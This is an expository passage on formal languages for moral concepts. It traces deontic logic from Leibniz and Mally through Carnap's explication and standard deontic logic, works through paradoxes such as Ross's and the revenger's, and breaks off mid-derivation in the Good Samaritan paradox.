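# Formal languages for moral concepts: obligation, permission and the least-worst outcome

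## What a formal language for moral concepts is

A formal language is a fixed vocabulary and grammar, with rules for what each formula means and what follows from it. Arithmetic notation is the most familiar example. A formal language for moral concepts is an attempt to give words like "obligatory", "permitted" and "better" meanings so exact that people can work out the consequences of a moral statement by following rules. Most of this work is in deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies duty and permission. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established it as a field of its own in 1951, though the idea is much older.

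Anyone building a formal language for moral concepts has to work out which symbols and rules it needs, and why evaluative words such as "cruel" or "fair" are so much harder to formalize than "forbidden". They also have to find out whether people can, in practice, write whole principles and real rules in the language correctly and have a machine check the result.

### A small language about a lamp

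A simple formal language might describe only a lamp and its switch. Its vocabulary has two sentence letters, s for "the switch is on" and g for "the lamp glows", plus the signs ¬ ("not") and → ("if ... then") and a pair of brackets. Its grammar has three rules, which apply whatever the letters mean: a letter is a formula; ¬ in front of a formula makes a formula; and → between two formulas, with brackets around the whole, makes a formula. So (s → g) is a formula, but "→ ¬ s" is not.

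The semantics connects the formulas to the world by specifying when each is true. Each letter is either true or false. ¬A is true exactly when A is false. (A → B) is false only when A is true and B is false, so (s → g) is true whenever the switch is off, whatever the lamp is doing. Logicians call this a material conditional. It is weaker in meaning than the everyday "if", and this difference causes much of the trouble with moral conditionals.

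Finally, the language has rules of inference, which let you derive new formulas from old ones. This example needs only one rule, which lets you write B if you have A and (A → B). Given s and (s → g), for instance, you may write g. A person or a machine can apply the rule without knowing that g has anything to do with lamps. We use the semantics to check whether the rule is a good one. Of the four combinations of truth and falsity for s and g, only one makes both s and (s → g) true, and g is also true in that one, so the rule never leads from truths to a falsehood.

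### Possible worlds

You can find out whether any sentence of the lamp language is true by looking at the lamp, but not whether it is necessarily true. "The lamp glows" and "the lamp glows or it does not" may both be true right now, but only the second had to be. Obligation is like necessity in this respect, because you can know that someone returned a car without knowing whether she was obliged to.

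An operator is a symbol that turns a sentence into a new sentence. The negation sign ¬ is an operator, and the truth of ¬p depends only on the truth of p. "Necessarily" and "it is obligatory that" are also operators, but the truth of the sentences they form depends on more than that. Logicians usually analyze them using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every sentence is either true or false and never both. Using possible worlds doesn't require believing that they exist. "Necessarily p" is true when p holds in every world that counts as possible from the world you are in, and "possibly p" is true when p holds in at least one of them.

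In a model of such a language, "from where you stand" corresponds to a relation that fixes which worlds count from which. Logicians can express different concepts by changing that relation. If the worlds that count are those the laws of physics allow, the operator expresses physical necessity. If they are the morally acceptable worlds, it expresses obligation, which is the idea behind standard deontic logic, the benchmark system of the field. Whatever is physically necessary happens, but people often break obligations, so the actual world need not be among the acceptable ones.

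These are the main symbols:

| Symbol | Read as | True when |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p | not p | p is false |
| p & q | p and q | both are true |
| p ∨ q | p or q | at least one is true |
| p → q | if p then q | p is false or q is true |
| p ↔ q | p if and only if q | p and q are both true or both false |
| □p | necessarily p | p is true in every world that counts |
| ◇p | possibly p | p is true in at least one world that counts |
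| Op | it is obligatory that p | in the benchmark system, p is true in every acceptable world |

### A borrowed car

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) begins with an everyday case in which you have borrowed a friend's electric car. With one duty added, this case uses nearly every part of a moral language.

- You must return it by noon.
- If you will not return it by noon, you must phone.
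- The least you can do is bring it back on time with the charge it had when you took it.
- Buying your friend dinner on top of that is more than duty asks.

The phone call has been added. Let r stand for "you return the car by noon", t for "you telephone", c for "the car has the same charge as before" and b for "you buy dinner".

Competent speakers easily draw conclusions from these sentences. The encyclopedia's entry gives some of them: it is impermissible not to return the car by noon, it is optional to return it with a full charge (presumably because the battery was not full to begin with), and someone who does only the least she can do does not buy dinner. A formal language should let us derive those conclusions by rule without also letting us derive absurd ones.

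The first line is easily written in symbols as Or. The second is a conditional obligation, one that holds given some circumstance, and has its own notation. O(t|¬r) means "given that you do not return the car by noon, it is obligatory that you phone". The third and fourth lines compare ways of behaving that may all satisfy the duty to be back by noon, so O alone is not enough to express them.

The first line and the last use different kinds of word. "Must" is a deontic term, a word about what is required, allowed or forbidden. "Better" is an evaluative term, a word about how good or bad something is. The encyclopedia's entry lists both kinds among the notions that deontic logic studies, but they behave differently. For the most part, an act is either obligatory or not, whereas goodness comes in degrees. Some evaluative terms also describe, and philosophers call these thick terms. For example,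 to call an act cruel is to say that it is bad and that it involves suffering. "More than duty asks" is both evaluative and deontic, because to call the dinner that is to say that it is good and that it isn't required.

The moral philosophy of the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) illustrates why one might not want to define one family of terms by the other, for example "obligatory" as "best". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Ethics*, it has a theory of the good and a separate theory of law. Goodness is a matter of perfection, which has degrees, while the theory of law consists of principles to comply with. Leibniz connected the two with the thesis that complying with the law is necessary and sufficient for achieving the good. Many people would deny this thesis. If a formal language defined one kind of term by the other,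 a thesis of this sort would be true by definition, and the people who deny it could not state their view in that language.

A second distinction is between the form of a moral statement and its content. "It is obligatory to return the car" has the same form as "it is obligatory to burn heretics". By the same rule, the first implies that keeping the car is forbidden, and the second implies that sparing heretics is forbidden. Both inferences are valid, but whether either premise is true depends on its content, which no rule of inference can settle. This limits what a formal language can do, but it also means that people with opposed moral views could share one.

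### "Let us calculate!"

For most of his life, Leibniz worked on what he called a universal characteristic, a system of written signs for ideas. *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat, 2012), first published in French in 1901, explains that he wanted every subject to have signs people could reason with, as they do with numerals and the signs of algebra. The symbols of chemists and astronomers, by contrast, only stand for things. In Leibniz's system, simple ideas would get simple signs, and complex ideas would get combinations of them. Every fallacy would then appear on the page as an error of calculation, as jarring as a mistake in grammar.

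Leibniz thought ethics needed this more than mathematics did. Figures in geometry and checks in arithmetic tend to expose mistakes, but moral argument relies on ordinary words, whose double meanings hide errors. He wrote to Galloys in 1677 that with the right signs we could "reason in metaphysics and in ethics more or less as in geometry". Two people in dispute would take up their pens, call in a friend as arbiter if they wished, and say "Let us calculate!" He guessed that a few chosen people could complete the work in five years, with morals and metaphysics ready in two, but he never completed it.

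By 1670 Leibniz regarded jurisprudence as logic applied to moral questions, and he had begun to write political arguments in the form of proofs. One, from 1669, concerned the choice of a king of Poland. Another, from 1671, recommended that Louis XIV conquer Egypt, as a way of diverting French armies from Holland. Couturat notes that Leibniz wrote both at the instigation of his patron, Baron Boineburg. This is a reason for caution, because when a proof reaches a conclusion that a patron had in mind beforehand, its premises need examining, and calculation can't do that. Two people who calculate carefully from different premises will still disagree. At most, the method can show them exactly where they disagree, which is still useful.

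### Obligation as what a good person cannot fail to do

Leibniz's definitions of the basic deontic terms are a smaller piece of his work, but they have lasted better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz* sets them out. The obligatory is what is necessary for a good person (*vir bonus*, "good man"), the permitted is what is possible for one, and the forbidden is what is impossible. What is not obligatory is "contingent" for a good person, by which Leibniz meant "not necessary". For Leibniz, a good person obeys all laws, harms nobody and is benevolent to everyone.

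Leibniz also defined necessity and possibility in terms of "cases". Something is necessary if it is true in every case, and possible if it is true in some case. Together, the two sets of definitions make the obligatory whatever happens in every case in which a person acts as a good person does. Several laws follow almost immediately. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, because what happens in every such case happens in at least one (assuming that there are any). To forbid an act is to oblige people to omit it, because an act that happens in none of these cases is omitted in all of them. In *Leibniz and the Square*, Johns (2014) traces this "logic of duties" to the Aristotelian square of opposition, a diagram of how "all", "some", "none" and "not all" imply and exclude one another.

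The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the comparison between duty and necessity to Islamic thought at least as far back as the tenth century, long before Leibniz. Leibniz's derivation closely resembles one that the American logician Alan Ross Anderson published in 1958, nearly three hundred years later. But his account has no equivalent of the relation in the modern theory that fixes which worlds count from the standpoint of a given world.

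The definition gives the right answers for returning the car and buying dinner if a good person always has the car back by noon but only sometimes buys dinner. Returning the car is then obligatory, and dinner is permitted but not obligatory. But Leibniz's good person is benevolent to everyone. If her benevolence moves her to buy dinner every time, dinner is necessary for her and therefore obligatory, and the definition no longer separates duty from generosity. The phone call is a more serious problem. Someone who always returns the car on time never has to phone to say she'll be late, so a borrower who has decided to keep the car until three can't work out what she should do from what good people do.

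The definition is also circular, because a good person is partly someone who obeys all laws, and we can't identify such people without already knowing what the laws require. Johns reads Leibniz as deriving the deontic terms from the moral qualities of a good person, and obligation is itself one of those qualities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the circularity and the problem about generosity against twentieth-century versions of the idea. Neither objection affects the laws that connect "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden", but both count against the definition as an account of what obligation is.

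### Mally and "self-determination"

The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally was the first person to publish a full formal system for "ought", in his 1926 book *The Basic Laws of Ought*. He came to the subject from politics. "In 1919, everybody was using the word self-determination", he wrote, and he wanted to understand the word clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic* quotes his account of how he immediately found the concept of ought unclear, so he turned to that concept instead. He decided that ought was the basic concept of all ethics, and that it could serve as a foundation only once someone had captured it in axioms. The logic was a means to what he called an exact system of pure ethics, which takes up more than half of the book.

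This is a wish for explication, the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one that serves the same purposes. The original concept, "self-determination", soon dropped out of view. It is a political term with a history and strong connotations of approval, and the axioms were instead written for "ought", which has a much barer meaning.

Mally wrote !A for "A ought to be the case". He also read it as "I want it to be the case that A", because people often express what they want in sentences about what ought to be. He therefore used one sign for both a theory of duty and a theory of correct willing. Some of his theorems surprised him, but he defended them. In 1939 Karl Menger showed that Mally's axioms also yield A ↔ !A, which means that something is the case if and only if it ought to be. For example, if you bring the car back at three, it follows that you ought to bring it back at three.

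## What makes a translation into symbols a good one

Mally's axioms and rules for deriving theorems were exact, but he translated "ought" badly. His symbol for it applied to everything that happens and to nothing else, which isn't what "ought" means. A good translation therefore needs more than exact rules. Its formulas must also stand in the right relation to the words they replace, and philosophers disagree about what that relation is, especially about how much of the ordinary meaning a formula may lose.

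### Two steps from ordinary words to symbols

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that every formalization is an idealization, meaning a deliberate simplification for the sake of clarity. In *The Structure of Values and Norms* (2001), he divides the process into two steps. Philosophers first turn ordinary language into a regimented philosophical language, which still consists of words but gives them tidier meanings. Then they turn the regimented language into symbols. Hansson claims that most of the simplification usually happens in the first step.

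His example is "ought", "duty" and "obligation". Moral philosophers commonly treat "John ought to", "it is a duty for John to" and "John has an obligation to" as synonyms, but ordinary speakers would sometimes accept only one or two of them. For example, a friend who has been coughing for a month ought to see a doctor, but few people would say that she has an obligation to. A night watchman has a duty to walk round the building because that is his job, while you have an obligation to return a borrowed car because of what you agreed with its owner. And it makes sense to say "You ought to buy your friend dinner, but you don't have to". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy preserves some of these differences. Its list of the notions that deontic logic studies has separate entries for "must", "ought" and "obligatory", though "duty" and "required" appear only in brackets after "obligatory".

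A philosopher who merges all these words gets a simpler theory but loses the differences between them. If O stands for the merged concept and b for "you buy dinner", the sentence about dinner becomes Ob & ¬Ob, which is a contradiction. The sentence was already contradictory before it was put into symbols, because "you ought to" and "you have to" mean the same in the regimented language.

Hansson (2007), in *La formalización en la filosofía*, illustrates both steps with the sentence "Roberta is permitted to enter the building". This ordinarily means that Roberta is free to enter and free to stay out. Philosophers change it in two ways. They apply permission to a state of affairs instead of an action, which gives "It is permitted that Roberta enters the building". They also use "permitted" in a sense compatible with "required", so that if Roberta has to enter, she is also permitted to. A logician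 then writes Pq, with q for "Roberta enters the building". The symbol P differs a good deal from the ordinary word "permitted", but most of the differences that matter to philosophy were already present in the philosophers' use of the word.

If Hansson is right, the use of symbols is a poor reason to distrust formal ethics, because an essay in plain English can be as far from ordinary usage as a page of formulas, and the difference is harder to notice. Hansson also points out that utilitarians use a mathematical model when they add up values, yet this model has attracted far less hostility than other formal models. He suspects this is because the mathematics is so easy.

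### Carnap's four criteria

The German-American philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the kind of replacement that Mally attempted "explication". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap's understanding of it was partly influenced by Karl Menger's view of definitions in mathematics. Menger also found the fatal theorem in Mally's system. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, quote the four requirements that Carnap set out in 1950. The new concept must be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple, though all four are matters of degree.

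Before judging a replacement for a concept, we have to settle which use of the concept it should replace. The logician Alfred Tarski, for example, gave an exact definition of "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", but not as it occurs in "true friend". For "obligatory", we might choose the moral sense in which it is obligatory to return a friend's car, rather than the sense in which a toast is obligatory at a wedding. Standard deontic logic offers "true in every acceptable world" as a candidate replacement.

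The new concept can be similar to the old one without applying to exactly the same things. Carnap's example was the word "fish", which in ordinary usage once covered whales. Biologists excluded them because a concept without whales was more useful. Defining "obligatory" as "true in every acceptable world" preserves a lot of what people mean by the word, including the laws that Leibniz derived, as long as there is at least one acceptable world. But the definition leaves out who has the obligation, to whom they owe it and how much it matters. It also makes some odd things obligatory, which leads to the paradoxes of standard deontic logic.

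The candidate is simple because it needs only one new operator. "Permitted" becomes ¬O¬p and "forbidden" becomes O¬p. It is also fairly exact because it has an explicit truth condition, but this condition is only as exact as the word "acceptable", which the logic does not define.

Fruitfulness, or usefulness in further theorizing, is harder to judge. In the candidate's favour, logicians can apply to obligation what they already know about necessity. Hansson adds that people notice much sooner in deontic logic than in informal discussion that they can define "ought", "may" and "forbidden" in terms of one another. But ethics has no equivalent of the biologist's success with whales. Physicists can justify their concept of heat by experiment, without going back to "warm" and "cold". Hansson argues that the philosopher's concepts of goodness and permission are justified only by clarifying the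 ordinary ones. If a replacement for "obligatory" loses contact with the ordinary word, philosophers can't use measurements to justify it instead.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck think that similarity and fruitfulness conflict in all formalization, which they call a paradox. A formal concept that matched the ordinary one in every respect would teach us little, but it must match in some respects to teach us about the ordinary concept at all. Ethics is an especially awkward case, because a formal concept of obligation is hardly fruitful unless it tells us something about obligation in the ordinary sense.

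The British philosopher Peter Strawson pressed this worry against Carnap. He said that to replace a concept is "to change the subject", not to solve the typical philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is vague and ambiguous, so we lose nothing when they disappear. He had a good example in the word "confirm", which scientists use both when evidence makes a hypothesis likely and when it only adds support. The philosopher Carl Hempel had combined plausible assumptions about confirmation and derived the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Carnap showed that the absurdity came from mixing assumptions about likelihood with assumptions about added support.

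Some moral problems may well be like that, but a borrower who wonders whether she really has to phone isn't confused about a word. If she can't recognize the new concept's answer as being about what she has to do, then Strawson is right that the subject has changed.

Carnap's method allows different replacements for a concept to serve different purposes, so no one has to find the single correct one. Hansson agrees that different idealizations of the same concept complement each other.

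### When a formula fits a sentence

Carnap's criteria apply to whole concepts. A narrower question is whether a particular formula adequately translates a particular sentence. In *Adequate Formalization*, Baumgartner and Lampert (2007) try to answer this for first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some".

One requirement is correctness. If an inference is valid for the formulas, the corresponding inference in English should be valid too. This is hard to verify because every formula has infinitely many consequences, so you may find a failure but can never check every case. The requirement is also too easy to satisfy. You can make the argument "Cameron is a mother. Therefore, Cameron is a woman" formally valid by translating the premise as "Cameron is a mother and Cameron is a woman", but this just adds the conclusion to the premise.

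Baumgartner and Lampert therefore also require the formulas to be complete, meaning that they capture every logical dependency among the statements in the text. They combine both demands in one condition, which is that the formula and the sentence must have the same truth value in all circumstances, whatever the truth values of the letters. If several equivalent formulas meet this condition, they prefer the one whose grammar is closest to that of the sentence.

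In a good translation, every letter has to stand for something that could be true or false independently of the others. Most people would translate "Cameron is a mother or Cameron is a woman" as p ∨ q, with p for "Cameron is a mother" and q for "Cameron is a woman". Baumgartner and Lampert reject this formula because it allows p to be true and q false, and they take it to be incoherent that someone is a mother and not a woman. They propose (p & q) ∨ q instead, with p now standing for "Cameron has a child".

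Moral vocabulary seldom meets this standard. "The act was cruel" implies that the act involved suffering, but the inference is lost if we use one letter for each sentence. To keep it, we would have to write "cruel" as a conjunction, such as "bad and involving suffering", and philosophers dispute whether the word can be divided this way. Baumgartner and Lampert accept that, in general, their standard lets people formalize far fewer sentences than they usually suppose without first answering difficult questions about meaning.

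The philosophers Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda are more lenient in *Criteria for Logical Formalization* (2013). They insist on reliability, which is close to correctness. A formula is inadequate if it makes intuitively bad arguments valid. Among reliable formulas, the more good arguments a formula makes valid, the better it is. Other things being equal, they also prefer formulas that follow the grammar of the sentence and contain few logical symbols.

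Peregrin and Svoboda disagree with Baumgartner and Lampert about whether logic can correct our intuitions. Peregrin and Svoboda favour reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust general rules to fit our judgements about particular arguments and sometimes adjust the judgements to fit the rules. Baumgartner and Lampert object that we test formulas against those judgements. If the judgements can be revised, the criteria for a good formalization are only rules of thumb. They think formalizing an argument makes its structure clear but can't prove to a doubter that it is valid. When a moral formalism yields an unwelcome theorem, Baumgartner and Lampert would conclude that the translation was bad. Someone who accepts reflective equilibrium may instead keep the theorem and change her mind about morality.

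### The revenger's paradox

Almost all logicians who work on obligation let logically equivalent sentences replace each other, so if A and B are true in exactly the same possible worlds, OA and OB are equivalent. It is hard to see how anyone could calculate without a rule like this, but it causes a problem that Hansson illustrates with what he calls the revenger's paradox.

Someone has murdered John's wife. Let m stand for "John kills the murderer", e for "John kills only people other than the murderer" and n for "John kills nobody". Exactly one of these must be true, so ¬m is logically equivalent to (e ∨ n). Suppose John ought not to kill the murderer, which we write as O¬m. If we replace ¬m with its equivalent, we get O(e ∨ n). In English, John ought either to kill only people other than his wife's murderer or to kill nobody.

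The formula O(e ∨ n) can be true even if killing strangers is unacceptable. If John also ought to kill nobody, n is true in every acceptable world, and this is enough to make the formula true. The English sentence misleads because it seems to offer John two ways to do his duty, one of which is to kill strangers. When we state a duty, we don't usually mention an alternative unless we think it is acceptable.

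Comparisons of value have the same problem. You would presumably rather receive 100 tomorrow than 50. "You receive 100" is logically equivalent to "you receive 100 and are robbed of all your money the day after, or you receive 100 and are not robbed". It follows by substitution that you prefer this disjunction to receiving 50, which sounds false. According to Hansson, the "or" redirects our attention, so that we hear a claim that each possibility is better than 50.

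One could avoid these results by giving up substitution. Some logicians have done so, using "hyperintensional" operators, which can treat logically equivalent sentences differently. Svoboda quotes Daniela Glavaničová as saying that the deontic paradoxes, together with failures of substitution, have been the main motivation for this approach. But without a general rule of substitution, even trivial steps, such as replacing O(p & q) by O(q & p), need their own justification. Hansson thinks it is better for most purposes to accept the strange consequences, except with the kind of permission that offers a choice.

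Hansson argues that moral concepts are so complex that any reasonably simple model will leave out something relevant, so a determined critic can always find a case that the model gets wrong. If nobody can fix the fault without making the model much more complicated, he would keep using it and bear its weaknesses in mind. Other philosophers are much stricter. Nicholas Rescher wrote in 1968 that a formal analysis must end with results "fully compatible with ordinary conceptions". Hector-Neri Castañeda held that we should choose the simpler of two theories only if both account for exactly the same data.

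Taken literally, Rescher's demand would rule out much of informal moral philosophy, since philosophers who treat "ought" and "obligation" as synonyms already depart from ordinary conceptions. Hansson's position is more realistic, but he doesn't say how large a loss of simplicity is too large, and his advice to bear the weaknesses in mind helps only users who know them. Someone who receives the English sentence as the output of a program may well be misled by it, unlike a logician who derives O(e ∨ n).

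### Jørgensen's dilemma

All these criteria assume that moral sentences can be true or false. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised a problem for this assumption in the late 1930s, which Alf Ross named Jørgensen's dilemma. On the usual definition, a conclusion follows from premises if it can't be false when they are true. "Return what you borrow!" is neither true nor false, and many philosophers think the same of norms in general. If so, nothing can follow from a norm. Yet "Return this car!" seems to follow from "Return what you borrow!" and "You borrowed this car". The same problem affects connectives such as ¬ and &, because they are defined by how the truth of a compound sentence depends on the truth of its parts.

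Hansson replies by changing what the formula represents. Even if "Jane ought to help her brother" can't be true or false, a description of the norm can be, such as the statement that a norm requiring this of Jane is valid according to a given moral code. He lets the formula Oa stand for this description and assumes that each norm corresponds to one such description, so a logic of the descriptions is indirectly a logic of the norms. *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* defends a similar conclusion about commands. It argues that they have no logic of their own, but that deontic logic, understood as description, is enough for reasoning about what people ought to do according to given commands.

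The reply lets these formulas be true or false, but it doesn't settle which logical laws hold. Suppose one rule of a club requires members to wear hats at dinner, and another, forgotten rule requires them to dine bareheaded. If both rules are in force, the descriptions Oh and O¬h are both true. But in the benchmark system they can't both be true if some world is acceptable. So anyone who reads O as a description still has to decide whether a code can contain valid norms that conflict.

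Other philosophers have tried to keep the norms themselves as premises and conclusions. The article *Lógica deóntica y verdad* (2006) discusses a proposal by Carlos Alchourrón and Antonio Martino to take logical consequence as basic instead of defining it through truth. Norms could then follow from one another without being true. Such a calculus would still need to explain how its formulas relate to what people say about their duties. Volpe (1999), in *A Minimalist Solution to Jørgensen's Dilemma*, starts from a concept of truth that contains little more than the schema "The proposition that p is true if and only if p". On this view, anyone who accepts that Jane ought to help her brother can also call it true that she ought to. For someone building a formal language, Hansson's reply has the advantage of leaving ordinary logic unchanged.

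### Tests for a moral vocabulary

We can turn these arguments into six tests for a formal vocabulary of moral terms.

1. Each formula has only one reading. Hansson (2013), in *Beyond Language*, proposes that if two uses of a word need different formalizations, this is a strong reason to distinguish them in informal philosophy too.
2. The language has stated truth conditions. Carnap's requirement of exactness covers this, and without it Baumgartner and Lampert could not compare a formula with a sentence.
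3. The inferences it allows are acceptable, as both Baumgartner and Lampert and Peregrin and Svoboda require.
4. People who hold opposed moral theories can state their views in it.
5. A person or a machine can work out what follows from a set of formulas in a reasonable time.
6. People who aren't logicians can read a formula well enough to notice that it is wrong.

Neutrality, computability and readability follow from Leibniz's hope that two opponents could settle a dispute by calculating, not from these theorists of formalization. The opponents would need a language that favors neither of them, a calculation that ends and formulas that both understand.

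No vocabulary is likely to do well on all six. Giving "must", "ought" and "duty" separate symbols removes ambiguity, but it makes formulas harder to read and gives their writers more to disagree about. Stated truth conditions can conflict with neutrality. People who deny that duty always requires the best outcome couldn't accept "true in the best worlds" as the meaning of O. "True in the acceptable worlds" would suit them, but only because it leaves open what makes a world acceptable. Hansson's reading of O as validity according to a code is also neutral, but when one person asserts Op and another denies it, they contradict each other only if they mean the same code.

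Improving a logic's inferences can also make it harder to calculate with. Dropping substitution blocks the revenger's paradox but removes one of the most useful rules for calculating. If the logic keeps substitution, someone has to make sure that John doesn't read O(e ∨ n) as permission to kill a stranger.

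## Obligation as a logical operator

Mally's system failed because he stated plausible principles about "ought" using a conditional too weak to express them. A fairly small repair turns his system into standard deontic logic, but the rule the repair depends on also produces that logic's best-known paradoxes.

### Mally's axioms

Mally started from ordinary propositional logic. He added the sign ! for "ought to be the case" and the letter U for "the unconditionally obligatory", a state of affairs that ought to be the case whatever else is true. He wrote "A requires B" as A → !B, using the material conditional. These are his five axioms, with the fourth in the tidied form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in its entry on Mally:

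| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| I | If A requires B, and B implies C, then A requires C | ((A → !B) & (B → C)) → (A → !C) |
| II | If A requires B and A requires C, then A requires both | ((A → !B) & (A → !C)) → (A → !(B & C)) |
| III | A requires B if and only if it ought to be that if A, then B | (A → !B) ↔ !(A → B) |
| IV | The unconditionally obligatory ought to be the case | !U |
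| V | The unconditionally obligatory does not require its own negation | ¬(U → !¬U) |

All five axioms sound reasonable in words, but "B implies C" in axiom I means only that the material conditional B → C is true, which it is whenever B is false or C is true. Axiom I implies, for example, that if a thief ought to go to jail, and he is so ill that he will die if he goes there, then he ought to die.

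Menger's theorem has the same source. It has two halves, and this proof differs slightly from his. Suppose first that A is true, for example that you bring the car back at three.

1. !U, by axiom IV.
2. U → A, because a material conditional with a true second part is true.
3. !A, from 1 and 2 by axiom I. (Let the first letter in the axiom stand for any truth.)

So whatever is the case ought to be the case. Now suppose that A ought to be the case but is false.

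1. U → !A, because !A is true.
2. A → ¬U, because A is false.
3. U → !¬U, from 1 and 2 by axiom I.
4. This contradicts axiom V, so A can't be false.

In Mally's system, whatever ought to be the case is the case. Menger concluded that Mally's obligation sign, !, was superfluous, because anyone could insert it into a formula or delete it at will. Mally had noticed that some of his theorems seemed to identify what ought to be with what is, and he thought he had discovered a special concept of "correct willing", or willing in accordance with the facts.

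### How logicians repaired the system

Menger attributed the collapse to ordinary two-valued logic, while the encyclopedia's entry attributes it mainly to axioms I and III. Axiom I is enough to cause the collapse when combined with either III and V or IV and V. Axioms IV and V are harmless by themselves.

One way to repair the system is to keep the axioms and replace the underlying logic with relevance logic, in which a conditional needs a real connection between its parts. The fact that you bring the car back at three then no longer makes it true that U implies it, so the first proof stops at step 2. Neither half of the collapse can be derived, but most of the theorems Mally found plausible still can. Replacing → with "necessarily, if ... then" does not help, because both halves of the collapse can still be derived.

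Intuitionistic logic, which drops the law that either A or ¬A holds, blocks only the second half. It still follows that whatever happens ought to happen, and on the usual definition "permitted" means the same as "obligatory". The resulting system is therefore useless as a logic of duty, though it is nearly identical to one that engineers use to verify digital circuits.

The other way is to change the axioms. In 2013 Stefania Centrone dropped axiom III and turned axiom I into a rule of inference, which applies only when B → C is provable. We can't prove by logic alone that U implies that you bring the car back at three, so the collapse disappears. If we read U as a logical truth, her system is equivalent to standard deontic logic.

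### Standard deontic logic

Von Wright came to the subject from the logic of necessity. McNamara and Prakken explain in *Introduction* that the standard system replaces one principle in a familiar logic of necessity. Logicians replace "what is necessary is true", which is plainly wrong for obligation, with "what is obligatory is permitted".

The system adds one operator, O, and uses it to define the other deontic terms. Versions of this scheme go back to William of Ockham in the fourteenth century.

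| Term | Definition | True when |
|---|---|---|
| p is forbidden | O¬p | p is false in every acceptable world |
| p is permitted | ¬O¬p | p is true in at least one acceptable world |
| p is omissible | ¬Op | p is false in at least one acceptable world |
| p is optional | ¬Op & ¬O¬p | p is true in some acceptable worlds and false in others |

Everything is then exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. Philosophers have often mistakenly called the optional "indifferent". Buying your friend dinner is optional, but it is not a matter of indifference.

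The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the following axioms and rules:

- Every tautology is an axiom. (A tautology is a formula that is true whatever the truth values of its letters, such as p ∨ ¬p.)
- Axiom K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is too, so is its second part.
- The no-conflict axiom: Op → ¬O¬p. If something is obligatory, its opposite is not.
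- Modus ponens: from p and p → q, infer q.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, so is Op.

In this semantics, Op means that p is true in every acceptable world. The semantics also requires that, from the standpoint of each world, at least one world is acceptable. This requirement makes the no-conflict axiom valid, because p and ¬p can't both be true in the same world.

From the first sentence of the borrowed-car case, Or (with r for "you return the car by noon"), we can now derive that it is forbidden not to return the car by noon:

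1. Or (premise)
2. r → ¬¬r (tautology)
3. O(r → ¬¬r) (necessitation, from 2)
4. O(r → ¬¬r) → (Or → O¬¬r) (axiom K)
5. Or → O¬¬r (modus ponens, from 3 and 4)
6. O¬¬r (modus ponens, from 1 and 5)

By the definition of "forbidden", line 6 means that ¬r is forbidden.

Steps 2 to 5 also work for any other provable conditional, which gives a derived rule called inheritance. If p → q is provable, so is Op → Oq. This means that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. The rule is the same idea as Mally's axiom I, restricted to provable conditionals.

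The inheritance rule is useful for deriving one obligation from another. For example, if you ought to give your pets food that isn't poisonous, then you ought to give them food. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) uses the rule to detect conflicts between norms. If one norm requires you to drive home slowly and another forbids you to drive, the first implies by inheritance that you have a duty to drive, which conflicts with the second.

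### Ross's paradox

Alf Ross published the earliest challenge to inheritance in 1941. Let m stand for "you mail the letter" and b for "you burn the letter".

1. Om (premise)
2. m → (m ∨ b) (tautology)
3. Om → O(m ∨ b) (inheritance, from 2)
4. O(m ∨ b) (modus ponens, from 1 and 3)

If you ought to mail the letter, then you ought to mail it or burn it, so someone who burns it has apparently fulfilled an obligation.

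Many logicians consider this harmless, for the same reason as in the revenger's paradox. The formula doesn't make burning the letter acceptable, since someone who burns it still breaks the duty to mail it. The English sentence misleads only because people don't usually mention unacceptable alternatives.

The linguist von Fintel (2012), in *The best we can (expect to) get?*, supports this defence with tests. "You ought to mail it or burn it" suggests that you may choose, an effect known as free choice permission. He argues that listeners infer the choice from the speaker's wording, and that it isn't part of what the sentence means. If it were, "You don't have to wear a tie or a scarf" could be true when you have to wear a tie, because you would have no choice. But people take it to mean that you don't have to wear either.

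Cariani (2013), in *‘Ought’ and Resolution Semantics*, thinks the conclusion of Ross's argument is false. He replaces the acceptable worlds with the options relevant in the context, a ranking of them, and a benchmark that separates the permissible from the impermissible ones. You ought to do something if all the best options are ways of doing it and no relevant way of doing it falls below the benchmark. Suppose that Joan can attend her classes, stay at home or burn down the philosophy department. She ought to attend her classes, but it is false that she ought to attend them or burn down the department, because burning it down falls below the benchmark. Cariani can still accept that you ought to feed your pets, since feeding them poisoned food isn't normally a relevant option.

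Part of the disagreement is about how people use English. Cariani thinks one can reasonably doubt that "Lynn ought to wear a tie or a scarf" follows from "Lynn ought to wear a scarf", and von Fintel finds his examples unpersuasive. Cariani's theory also gives a worse answer in the revenger's paradox. Once killing strangers is a relevant option, the theory implies that it is false that John ought not to kill his wife's murderer, because one way of not killing the murderer is to kill strangers instead. Cariani could reply that this option isn't usually relevant, but a duty not to kill someone shouldn't disappear when somebody mentions a worse crime.

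*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), which encodes obligations as computer programs, argues that there is no paradox because nobody has a basis for adding "or you burn it". But step 2 is a tautology, so rejecting it means changing ordinary logic. The paper's example program also contains a rule that if the letter is mailed, it is burned, which is a much stronger claim than Ross's "or".

### The Good Samaritan

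In 1958 the logician Arthur Prior described a paradox that involves "and" instead of "or". Let h stand for "Jones helps Smith" and s for "Smith has been robbed". Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed.

1. O(h & s) (premise)
2. (h & s) → s (tautology)
3. O(h & s) → Os (inheritance, from 2)
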